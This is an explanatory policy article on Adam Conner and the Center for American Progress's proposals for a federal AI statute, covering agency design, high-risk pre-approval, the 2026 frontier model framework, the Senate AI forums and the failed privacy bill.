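# Adam Conner and the Center for American Progress on federal AI legislation

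## Who Adam Conner is and where his view of AI law comes from

Adam Conner is the vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have urged Congress to pass a broad federal law on artificial intelligence and opposed bills that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Much of what they propose for AI goes back to an older argument about social media and other online services, which Conner saw from the companies' side.

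Conner started in Democratic politics. According to his Center for American Progress biography, he worked for the House Rules Committee, former Virginia governor Mark Warner's political action committee, and John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign. In 2007 he founded Facebook's Washington office. He spent seven years on the company's privacy and public policy team, where he built its outreach to government and politicians and directed its work on elections. He then became a vice president of Brigade, a civic engagement platform that Sean Parker co-founded, and later the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company.

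CAP then hired him as the first head of a new technology policy team. In the announcement, Neera Tanden, CAP's president at the time, gave three reasons for creating it, none of them about AI: consumers lacked protection, technology companies had power over democracy, and platforms were helping to radicalize people.

CAP is close to the Democratic Party. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, founded it in 2003. Tanden left it to work in Joe Biden's White House, and her successor, Patrick Gaspard, had been Barack Obama's White House political director. When CAP held an event on technology regulation, Conner opened it, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar gave the keynote, and Obama's former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission sat on the panel. As a charity, CAP may not campaign for candidates. Its sister organization, the Center for American Progress Action Fund,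 has more freedom, and Conner published a report there criticizing House Republicans for voting for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. CAP describes its positions as independent, and formally they are, but it is fair to read its proposals as drafts meant mainly for Democratic lawmakers and officials.

### The lesson of social media

On the day CAP announced his appointment, Conner explained the move in an op-ed for the news site Morning Consult. He recalled trying, at 23, to persuade skeptical political operatives that an online network would change their work. Few of them asked what the growth of such companies might lead to, and "we were happy to let those questions go unanswered." After the 2016 election, he wrote, he could no longer avoid asking what part technology had played. He also faulted the federal government, which he thought was falling further behind every day.

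Congress had done little to regulate online services. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post. A 1998 law protects the data of children under 13. There is no general federal privacy law for adults, and no federal agency oversees online services as a whole.

CAP's fullest account of the consequences is *How To Regulate Tech*, a November 2021 report that Conner wrote with Erin Simpson, then associate director of his team. Simpson and Conner (2021) list fraud, discrimination, pervasive surveillance and abuse of small businesses, among many other harms. They blame business decisions, market failures, gaps in the law and weak enforcement, which together made predatory practices normal across the industry, and they deny that the internet could not have flourished without these harms. Lawsuits came after the damage and moved too slowly to fix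 it alone. They conclude that government needs the staff and the legal power to act before a new industry's practices become entrenched.

That lesson depends on comparing the internet as it grew up with one that Congress regulated early, a comparison nobody can make. Simpson and Conner concede that the lightly regulated internet brought benefits, and by their figures internet businesses produced a tenth of US economic output, about as much as manufacturing. Defenders of light regulation would credit the lack of rules for some of that growth. Where the failure was one of enforcement, a new statute would not fix it, since the new law would need enforcing too. This is presumably why Simpson and Conner spend so much effort on the regulator as well as on the rules.

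### The 2021 design

Simpson and Conner propose what they call a hybrid. Congress would ban the most harmful practices in the statute. For everything else, it would name a few principles that a regulator would turn into detailed rules, an approach called principles-based regulation that CAP's later AI proposals also use. For most online services, the principles would be competition, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Congress would also tell the regulator what to weigh when writing a rule, including innovation and the interests of everyone who uses a given market.

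Suppose a job site uses an algorithm to decide who sees which advertisement. The statute could ban the site from targeting job ads by race. The regulator would write rules on questions such as whether the site must also test its algorithm for skewed results, how often and by what measure, and could revise them when the technology changed. Simpson and Conner think clear bans suit old and stable markets especially well, while rule-making can keep up with new ones. But because regulators are hard to run well, they prefer plain statutory rules wherever feasible, or structural separation, which forbids a company to both run a marketplace and compete in it.

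The obligations would grow with a company's power. The general rules would apply to every online service except infrastructure, such as web hosts, that had opted into a separate regime with its own duties and protections. The largest companies would count as "gatekeepers" and face closer supervision. Simpson and Conner suggest that a company might qualify if it had a market share of 30 percent or more, or a persistently high Q ratio, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Their model is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that singles out firms whose failure could endanger the financial system.

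All this needs a regulator with money and with experts who understand both the technology and its social effects. It would investigate companies, refer cases to other agencies and lend its specialists to existing industry regulators. Simpson and Conner consider both a new agency and a stronger existing one but do not choose between them, writing that "Form should follow function." This leaves a lot undecided, because a new agency would have to build its staff and authority from nothing, while an existing one would keep its old limits. Simpson and Conner also warn of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

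The design has also become harder to carry out since 2021. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts would now scrutinize a regulator working from broad principles more closely, unless Congress spelled out the regulator's powers.

Simpson and Conner already count AI services and algorithmic decision-making systems among the online services they want to cover. But they define an online service as one that does not work without the internet. That definition would not cover a hospital or an employer that ran a model entirely on its own machines, so a law for AI could not simply copy it.

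### From online services to AI

While Congress did nothing, CAP also appealed to federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was considering rules on commercial surveillance and had called for comments. In November 2022, Conner and Marc Jarsulic, CAP's chief economist, responded that such rules were "long overdue" (Conner and Jarsulic 2022).

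ChatGPT came out nine days after the date on that comment. On March 9, 2023, Conner spoke at a conference in Washington on Big Tech and speech. Congress had been stuck on the subject for years, with many Republicans complaining that platforms took down too many posts and many Democrats complaining that they took down too few. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Congress Should Focus on Tech Regulation, Said Former Tech Industry Lobbyist* (2023) that Conner wanted lawmakers to drop that quarrel and regulate technology, especially new technology. He said it was a fallacy to claim, as many in the industry did, that any change to existing law, including Section 230, could only make the internet worse, because that claim assumes today's internet is the best one possible. He added that AI would completely change the debate over speech anyway, and that Congress should draft AI laws now.

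Conner said that Congress should begin with privacy, antitrust and child safety, and that success there would show Americans the internet can improve and make later changes easier. None of these areas is specific to AI, and he and Simpson had already asked Congress to act on privacy and antitrust in 2021. At this stage his AI policy was largely his internet policy with a new reason to act quickly. The proposals for a separate AI statute came later in 2023.

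The White House was also pressing Congress. That same week, Macgillivray (2023), in *Remarks of Alexander Macgillivray at the State of the Net Conference*, reminded his audience that President Biden had called in January for bipartisan legislation "to hold Big Tech accountable." Biden could not enact such a law himself, and for AI his administration had already turned to something weaker than a statute.

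### The Blueprint and the legal terms

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It contains five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

- Systems should be safe and effective, which calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.
- People should not face algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment by an automated system because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait.
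- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say over the use of their data.
- People should know when an automated system is in use, and should get an explanation of how it contributed to outcomes that affect them.
- People should be able to opt out in favor of a human where that is appropriate, and to reach someone who can put errors right.

The Blueprint has no legal force and includes a notice that it is non-binding. Congress never voted on it, and the office that wrote it has no power to make law. It creates no penalty and gives no one a right to sue. It matters to CAP as a source of ready-made content for a statute. Alondra Nelson, who led the office's work on the Blueprint, later became a fellow at CAP.

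Only a statute could make those principles binding on companies across the economy. Both chambers of Congress must pass a statute, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A statute can create new duties and penalties, set up an agency, and stay in force until Congress repeals it.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It must rest on powers granted by the Constitution or existing statutes, and the next president can cancel it. Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order can still do a lot within those limits. In a 2023 response to the White House science office, CAP asked the president to order every agency to identify its existing powers over AI and to publish, within 90 days, a plan for using them. CAP also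 wanted each new federal regulation to come with an analysis of how it would apply to AI tools.

Voluntary commitments are promises that no statute enforces, such as the ones on testing and security that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. They can still have legal consequences. Lawyers at WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, advise companies to think carefully before making any and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. In August 2026 Conner wrote for CAP that the Trump administration's new framework for the most advanced AI models was voluntary in name only and amounted to a licensing system. He took up the questions the framework leaves open in an October 13 article for Lawfare, a legal affairs site. His complaint about social media, by contrast, was that government had stayed out altogether.

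Preemption occurs when federal law replaces or blocks state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. It can instead set a federal floor, a set of minimum protections that states may exceed. The choice matters a great deal for AI because states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would have combined national rules with a temporary block on state laws.

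### Federal AI legislation in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States still has no comprehensive AI statute, only narrower laws. The Senate AI Caucus, on its page *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, counts 15 of its bills that have become law since 2019, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. In September, Roll Call found no consensus on broader legislation and a president opposed to regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). One bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, with duties that vary by the developer's size, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).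 It lapses unless it passes before the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027. Democrats then take control of both chambers. In mid-November, WilmerHale put them at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, and it expects AI to top the new agenda. Even if they won every seat missing from that count, they would fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this obstacle will favor a light-touch law. Senate Democrats are debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" and suggested a select committee on AI (Office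 of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The Center for American Progress (CAP) wants a committee of both chambers. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it bases its case on the danger of automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. This is very different from the consumer harms that Conner's team first worked on.

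## What the AI law they propose would do

CAP's fullest outline of an AI statute dates from the summer of 2023, when Conner's team was still focused mostly on consumers. Conner wrote it with Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy. Shahi and Conner (2023) sent a first version to the White House science office on July 7, and CAP published a revised one, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy*, on August 10. The outline takes up about two pages of a document that also covers jobs, elections and the climate. It lists the parts of a bill, with a few sentences on each, and a congressional office would have to do most of the drafting.

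A hypothetical case helps show how the parts of the law would fit together. Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, using credit history, court records and past addresses. A landlord turns away everyone who scores below 60. One applicant, Dana, scores 52 because the tool counted an eviction case that the court had dismissed. CAP has commented on real tools of this kind, telling two federal agencies that if nobody could find positive examples of automated tenant screening, "that should be a clear warning for regulators and the industry."

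### Two duties and a list of bans

The statute would begin with two of the Blueprint's five principles. People would have a legal right to safe and effective systems, which Congress could secure through a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The duty would continue through design and deployment, so the company could not test its tool only once. It would probably breach the duty if it never checked whether its eviction records included who won the case. But Shahi and Conner do not say how much checking would be enough, or how the company and the landlord would share the duty.

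The other principle would become an explicit ban on algorithmic discrimination. Shahi and Conner consider this essential because systems already widely used raise concerns about disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. If the system that scored Dana also rejected Black applicants more often than white applicants with equally good rent records, the company would have to justify the difference or fix it. How large the difference would have to be is another open question.

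Existing law already covers some discrimination by automated systems. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, under fair-housing law, and the company settled in 2024 for more than $2 million. Shahi and Conner want to leave the older civil rights laws as they are, add a ban written for automated systems in every sector, and have a regulator set out the details. A statutory ban would also be harder to undo. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, which he could do without Congress. He could not repeal a statute by order, though he could still neglect to enforce it.

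Choosing only two principles is a little odd. Shahi and Conner write in their summary that the national strategy should make the AI Bill of Rights binding law, but their detailed recommendation is to codify "some" of it. They leave privacy to a separate bill. The proposed statute has no separate provisions for the other two principles, notice with an explanation and access to a human, which are the ones Dana needs first. Federal credit-reporting law would normally require the landlord to tell her that a screening report had counted against her, but it would not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision.

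Congress would also outlaw specific practices, and a company that engaged in one could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. For instance, Congress might forbid companies from using dismissed eviction cases in tenant scores, even if those cases made the scores more accurate. This example is also invented, because Shahi and Conner call for a list of unlawful practices but don't supply one.

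### The agency and the major questions doctrine

A federal agency would turn the two principles into rules for particular technologies, practices or markets. For tenant screening, it might require companies to match court records to outcomes and test their scores every year for skewed results. As in 2021, CAP does not choose between a new agency and an existing one. Shahi and Conner see one difference from the earlier work on online services, which is that the methods social media companies developed for harmful content do not carry over easily to AI.

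They also insist that Congress delegate its authority specifically and clearly, because of the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a sweeping climate rule. On June 30, 2023, a week before the CAP letter, the Court relied on it again to strike down President Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

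If Congress told the agency to "make rules to keep automated systems safe," and the agency then required every tenant-screening company to get a license, the industry would argue that Congress had never given the agency so much power. That argument would be much weaker if Congress wrote into the statute that the agency may require tests and approval for systems that decide access to housing. The *Loper Bright* decision gives Congress another reason to be precise.

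This makes principles-based regulation harder than it sounds. It is attractive because Congress need not foresee every technology, but under the doctrine it is safer for Congress to foresee every major power the regulator will want. Congress could define the powers exactly (testing, licensing, recall) and define more loosely which systems they apply to. Shahi and Conner do not work out how to do this, and it is probably the hardest part of drafting the law.

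### High-risk uses and pre-approval

The law would allow the agency to designate some uses of AI, or whole sectors, as high-risk. It would require pre-approval for the riskiest and forbid some uses altogether. Shahi and Conner want the high-risk group to include not only public safety and national security but also areas where an automated system can have an outsize effect on someone's livelihood. They say health care and criminal justice need special care, and they cite employment and credit scoring from the European Union's AI Act. These examples don't include housing, but a tool that decides who gets a home would seem to qualify.

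It is less clear whether Dana's landlord could use the tool before the government had reviewed it. That depends on whether the tool counts as high risk or highest risk, and Shahi and Conner don't define the boundary. It is also unclear whether the review would be mandatory. They recommend that Congress "require pre-approval" for the highest-risk applications, but then write that those applications "should be able to go through a government review before deployment," which could describe an optional review. Anyone drafting a bill would have to choose between a mandatory license and an optional check, which are very different policies.

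### Liability, audits and the off switch

If the tool harmed Dana anyway, new or updated liability laws would determine who pays. Shahi and Conner want to hold designers, developers and deployers all to a high standard. In Dana's case, that could include the company, the landlord and perhaps the developer of a general-purpose model on which the tool was built. Shahi and Conner do not specify how liability would be divided, what the penalties would be, or whether Dana could sue on her own or would have to wait for the agency to act.

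Under the proposal, accountability "may include" certifications, audits and assessments. An auditor might run thousands of past applications through the tool and check its scores against which applicants later paid their rent. The proposal does not settle who would hire the auditor, how often audits would happen or whether anyone outside would see the results. Shahi and Conner are more specific about federal contractors, asking the president to make them assess their AI tools under a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and publish summaries.

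The last part of the proposal addresses threats to public safety or national security. Congress could require a technical kill switch in AI deployments, or let the president temporarily remove a dangerous system from interstate commerce. Shahi and Conner mention runaway artificial general intelligence as one such threat. They took inspiration from the RESTRICT Act, a 2023 bill on foreign technology that combined executive action with expedited roles for Congress and the courts. They point to Washington's difficulties in acting against TikTok and expect acting against a domestic AI system to be even harder. A kill switch would work on a model that runs on a company's servers but not on copies that people have already downloaded, a limit Shahi and Conner do not discuss.

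### Why CAP wants a law

In a 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, CAP wrote that "direct government regulation will be needed" for trustworthy AI. AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on July 21, between the letter and the revised version. The legislative proposals in the two are almost identical, so the commitments do not seem to have persuaded CAP to ask for less.

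A promise binds only the companies that make it, and they can later abandon it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote in Just Security in June 2026 that a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound." The tenant-screening company in the example might never have made a promise. In February 2026, Conner noted that Anthropic, a developer he otherwise praised for its values, had recently revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and backed away from earlier commitments.

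In February 2024 Shahi, Conner, Nicole Alvarez and Sydney Bryant published the CAP report *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone*. It calls on developers and deployers to safeguard their own systems without waiting for Congress, and to do more about the risks of third-party use, where one business builds a product on another's model. In a case like Dana's, if the screening company had built its tool on a large developer's model, the developer could forbid discriminatory uses in its terms of service, but it would have trouble finding out what the landlord did with the scores.

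### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses." Anthropic was willing to loosen its usage restrictions, except those on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly demanded that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grant full access by that Friday. Officials were considering threats to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would push defense contractors to drop its products, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the technology.

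Conner responded before the deadline in an article for CAP, *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example...* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since Claude could not be both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and too essential for it to do without. He defended Anthropic's right to set terms for its own product and called its stand admirable. But he thought usage policies were unlikely to succeed in limiting advanced models, especially when the customer is the government. Anthropic could see very little of what officials did on classified networks, and the dispute became public only after someone leaked that the military had used Claude in planning the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He therefore asked Congress to specify in law which government uses are prohibited.

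*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, adds the democratic objection that voters cannot remove the people who write a company's contract terms. Even a citizen who likes Anthropic's two limits has no say if the company drops them.

In this dispute the Pentagon was asking for all lawful uses, so a statute making a use unlawful would have excluded it from the Pentagon's request. A new ban would help more with autonomous weapons than with surveillance. Conner believes that mass surveillance of Americans would already be illegal, and he notes that federal courts have repeatedly found the administration's actions unlawful. If he is right, the problem is enforcement, and a second ban would help mainly if it came with inspections or another way to catch violations. In October his colleague Allison McManus asked Congress to put limits on military AI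 into the annual defense bill.

### The "voluntary" framework for frontier models

CAP's position faced a different test when the administration intervened forcefully over the most advanced models, usually called frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In May President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing such models, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, his former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow American AI.

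Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Later that month, The Next Web (2026) reported, the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict the launch of its latest model to roughly 20 government-approved partners. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch in July. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the order called for but declined to publish it.

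Conner set out his view on August 6 in another article for CAP, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, and Conner is sure that OpenAI took note. It is hard to prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, but it did state publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the same events as involuntary licensing.

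The legal basis was weak. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute plausibly authorized. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law did not easily support the action against Anthropic.

Conner objects mostly to licensing without a statute, and to the secrecy and the control it gives one person, rather than to licensing itself. He allows that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. He worries about what a president could do in secret, such as giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while the Democrats wait. He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict one. He wants any restriction to come with mandatory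 disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He and Shahi took a similar approach from the RESTRICT Act in 2023. Courts may require some of these safeguards anyway. If judges treated a model's output as protected speech, cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, would support requiring prompt decisions and judicial review.

A temporary power to restrict is weaker than pre-approval, because it lets a company release a model unless the government steps in, rather than making the company wait for the government to agree. The 2023 proposal contains both. In the August article, Conner explicitly asks only for the power to restrict, though he may still want pre-approval for frontier models, since "clear processes and requirements" could include it.

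The framework was still secret on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On the same day, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) discussed a separate voluntary commitment that the White House and leading AI companies had released. He also saw unanswered questions, but he welcomed the commitment as a step toward self-regulation. CAP has never thought self-regulation sufficient.

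### Whether pre-approval slows innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would object to licensing with or without a statute. He has argued for years, including in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, that people should be free to try new technologies without permission and that government should deal with harms as they appear. In this view, officials who must approve products in advance will tend to refuse or delay them because of harms they can imagine, and nobody sees the benefits that are lost. When the government took down Anthropic's models, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it an escalation of government intervention, even for people who dislike the company's views on regulation, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). Conner also objects to improvised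 rules, but he would replace them with a statute that Thierer would presumably oppose.

CAP gave two replies in 2023. It argued that accountability builds trust in AI products and pushes developers to design them responsibly. It also argued that companies will face regulation anyway, because European rules will become the global default if the United States writes none. Neither reply fully answers the objection. The argument about trust concerns audits and assessments, which need not delay a release. The European default has looked less certain since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, in some cases until late 2027 or beyond.

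CAP would reserve pre-approval for the highest-risk uses, where a mistake can be hard to reverse. Most companies would owe a duty of care and face audits, but could release products without permission. The experience of 2026 does not show how long companies that need approval would wait. OpenAI waited less than two weeks between its limited preview and the approval for a broad launch, but that was one large company dealing directly with the White House. A small tenant-screening firm might wait much longer if the agency had a backlog. Shahi and Conner set no deadline for a decision, and they do not say whether a company would need new approval each time it retrained its model.

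## The Senate forums, the 2024 roadmap and the privacy bill

While CAP was drafting its outline in the summer of 2023, the Senate was preparing to study AI. In June Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said ordinary committee hearings would not be enough and announced a series of AI Insight Forums. He hosted nine forums between September 13 and December 6 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy document, the Senate AI roadmap. Two of Conner's colleagues had spoken at the forums, and CAP thought the roadmap was too weak.

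### How the forums worked

Each forum had a topic, such as the workforce, elections or national security, and most had 15 to 21 invited speakers from companies, universities, unions and advocacy groups. The four hosts, formally the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote in the roadmap that they acted as moderators and wanted experts to challenge one another. Any senator could attend, but reporters and the public could not. At the first forum, senators in the audience could not ask questions, according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* for Tech Policy Press. From the second forum on, Schumer's office posted the speakers' written statements, which do not include responses from others in the room.

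Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent." Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, disagreed. He told Lazzaro (2023), for the Fortune newsletter *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that without cameras nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television. About 60 percent of attendees at the first forum were well-known technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but later sessions were more balanced.

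At that first forum, Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*. The question was so general that agreeing committed no one to a specific policy. On how to regulate, some guests wanted a new agency and others preferred existing ones, a choice CAP had also left open.

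Alondra Nelson spoke at the second forum and Patrick Gaspard at the third. Conner did not speak at any of the nine, and he seems to have made no public comment on them while they were running.

### Nelson on regulation and innovation

The second forum, on October 24, was about innovation. In her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), Nelson listed seven points on which she saw a growing consensus. Five of them, ranging from safe and effective systems to the freedom to opt out, come more or less directly from the Blueprint. She added that AI should work for national security and that the United States should set international standards rather than let others set them.

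Nelson granted that people might still disagree about a "specific policy lever." That was a large concession because the room included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto a week earlier that, in Miller's reading, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room," though she did not think it insurmountable.

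Nelson's other main claim was that regulation often spurs innovation. She credited the Clean Air Act with spreading the catalytic converter, the Clean Water Act with modern wastewater treatment, and federal aviation rules with quieter planes. She also argued that the lack of AI rules was already holding back innovation by making small businesses cautious and leaving researchers unsure where to focus.

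The examples show that companies can develop new technology to comply with rules. But they all involve something an inspector can measure, such as exhaust or noise, so regulators could set a limit and let engineers work out how to meet it. Nobody has an equally settled measure of whether a hiring tool is fair. The examples also leave out any products that the same rules delayed or prevented, which is what critics such as Adam Thierer worry about. Her point about cautious small businesses is plausible, but she gave no evidence for it.

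Nelson asked Congress for a data law, support for audits and risk assessments, a duty of care, and a ban on algorithmic discrimination. Shahi and Conner had asked for much the same in August, but she did not mention their proposal for pre-approval of the riskiest systems.

### Gaspard's plan for workers

On November 1 Gaspard, then CAP's president, spoke at the forum on the workforce, where five of the 15 speakers came from unions. In *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023), he cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI automation could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and a McKinsey forecast that 30 percent of today's working hours could be automated by 2030. Both forecasts date from 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and neither predicts unemployment. Nelson had cited the same Goldman Sachs report as predicting that AI could replace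 300 million jobs, a much stronger claim. Gaspard compared the McKinsey figure with the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. That comparison is shaky, since people whose tasks are automated may do other work. Gaspard acknowledged that the pace and scale of the change were very uncertain.

He took his main idea from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which established the 40-hour week partly to spread the available work among more people. He proposed five sets of tools:

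- **Shorter hours.** Congress could require paid leave, extend overtime pay or even encourage a four-day week. By Gaspard's figures, the salary threshold guaranteed overtime to 63 percent of full-time salaried workers in 1975 and to fewer than 15 percent in 2023.
- **Fewer layoffs.** Under worksharing, a company that would otherwise dismiss 20 of its 100 workers cuts everyone's hours by a fifth, and the workers collect partial unemployment benefits for the lost time. Only about half the states had active programs in 2020 and 2021, even though the federal government was paying for the benefits.
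- **A targeted job guarantee.** The government would act as employer of last resort in the hardest-hit regions during a transition.
- **Better unemployment insurance.** Benefits would be higher, last longer and cover independent contractors. People in threatened occupations could draw an allowance while they retrained, before losing their jobs.
- **Tax changes.** If AI displaced workers on a large scale, Congress would make sure that the companies profiting from it paid their share.

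Gaspard preferred this to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He accepted direct income support as part of the safety net, but he thought politicians could use a basic income as a pretext for abolishing programs that families depend on. He added that cash cannot provide the dignity many people find in work, or the prospect of rising pay.

His first objection is political, and Congress could answer it by keeping the existing programs. The second holds only if there is enough useful work. Shorter hours and worksharing can help a company through a temporary fall in demand for labor, but they help much less if employers permanently need few people. A job guarantee would then have to grow far beyond the hardest-hit regions, and Gaspard did not estimate the cost of that expansion.

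He also called for stronger rules on AI in hiring and promotion, and for bans on "pervasive automated workplace surveillance and algorithmic management technologies." He did not define these terms. Read broadly, "algorithmic management technologies" could include ordinary scheduling software, so a bill would need to specify which decisions managers may not hand over to a machine. For AI law in general, he singled out the same two Blueprint principles that Shahi and Conner had chosen.

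### Why privacy had to come first

By the spring of 2024 the forums had produced no legislation, but Congress had passed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Conner, Nelson and Ben Olinsky, a CAP senior vice president, responded with *Congress Must Take More Steps on Technology Regulation Before It Is Too Late*. They called the TikTok law Congress's only significant technology regulation in six years. They named four priorities for AI: guardrails for ethical development and deployment, protections for workers, civil rights protections against biased automated systems, and measures to protect elections from disinformation and deepfakes.

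They argued that all of this would be difficult without a privacy law, because AI developers build their models from data. If Congress did not pass privacy legislation now, they said, it would have to do so later, "before or as part of any AI regulation." This went further than Conner had in March 2023, when he listed privacy among the places to start. The argument holds better for some of the four priorities than for others. Rules on personal data would clearly affect a tool that scores tenants, but they would do little about a deepfake of a senator, whose face and voice are already public.

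A suitable bill was available in the draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, her Republican counterpart in the House, had agreed to on April 7. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Lawmakers Reach Landmark Agreement on Bipartisan, Bicameral Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2024) that it was the first comprehensive proposal to have both Cantwell's backing and support from both parties in both chambers.

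The draft covered any information that identifies a person or could reasonably be linked to one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it gave extra protection to sensitive data, including health, financial and genetic information and precise location, and let the FTC add categories. It would have allowed individuals to sue companies as soon as it took effect.

Two parts of the draft dealt with algorithms. One prohibited companies from collecting or using data in ways that discriminate, and required them to evaluate the design of certain algorithms and assess their impact. The other let people opt out when a company used an algorithm to make a consequential decision, such as one about housing, work or credit, a right that CAP's 2023 outline did not include. Dana, the rental applicant in the earlier example, might have been able to refuse the score and ask for a different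 kind of decision, depending on how the bill interacted with credit-reporting law.

Conner, Nelson and Olinsky called these provisions a solid foundation for later AI legislation. They still wanted stronger protection against discrimination, limits on abuses in online advertising, and access to data for researchers. CAP explained the last point in a letter for 15 researchers and organizations, described in *CAP authors letter addressing public interest research in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). The draft bill treated public interest research like a company's own research and allowed researchers only data that companies had already collected under the act.

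APRA would also have overridden many state privacy laws. The three authors did not list this among the changes they wanted, and they complained that Congress's inaction had left a "regulatory patchwork." CAP was evidently willing to consider preemption in a privacy law if the law offered strong national protections.

### How the privacy bill failed

A House subcommittee approved the draft in May. In June the leaders of the full committee circulated a new version without two provisions that Conner and his co-authors had praised as groundwork for AI law. It dropped the section on civil rights and algorithms, as Axios reported in *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), and the right to opt out of consequential decisions, as Akin Gump noted in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024).

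CAP then joined civil rights groups in a June 25 letter asking the committee to postpone its vote and restore the protections. If the committee refused, the signers wrote, "the bill should not advance," according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. CAP now opposed the bill in its new form, about two months after urging Congress to seize a rare opportunity.

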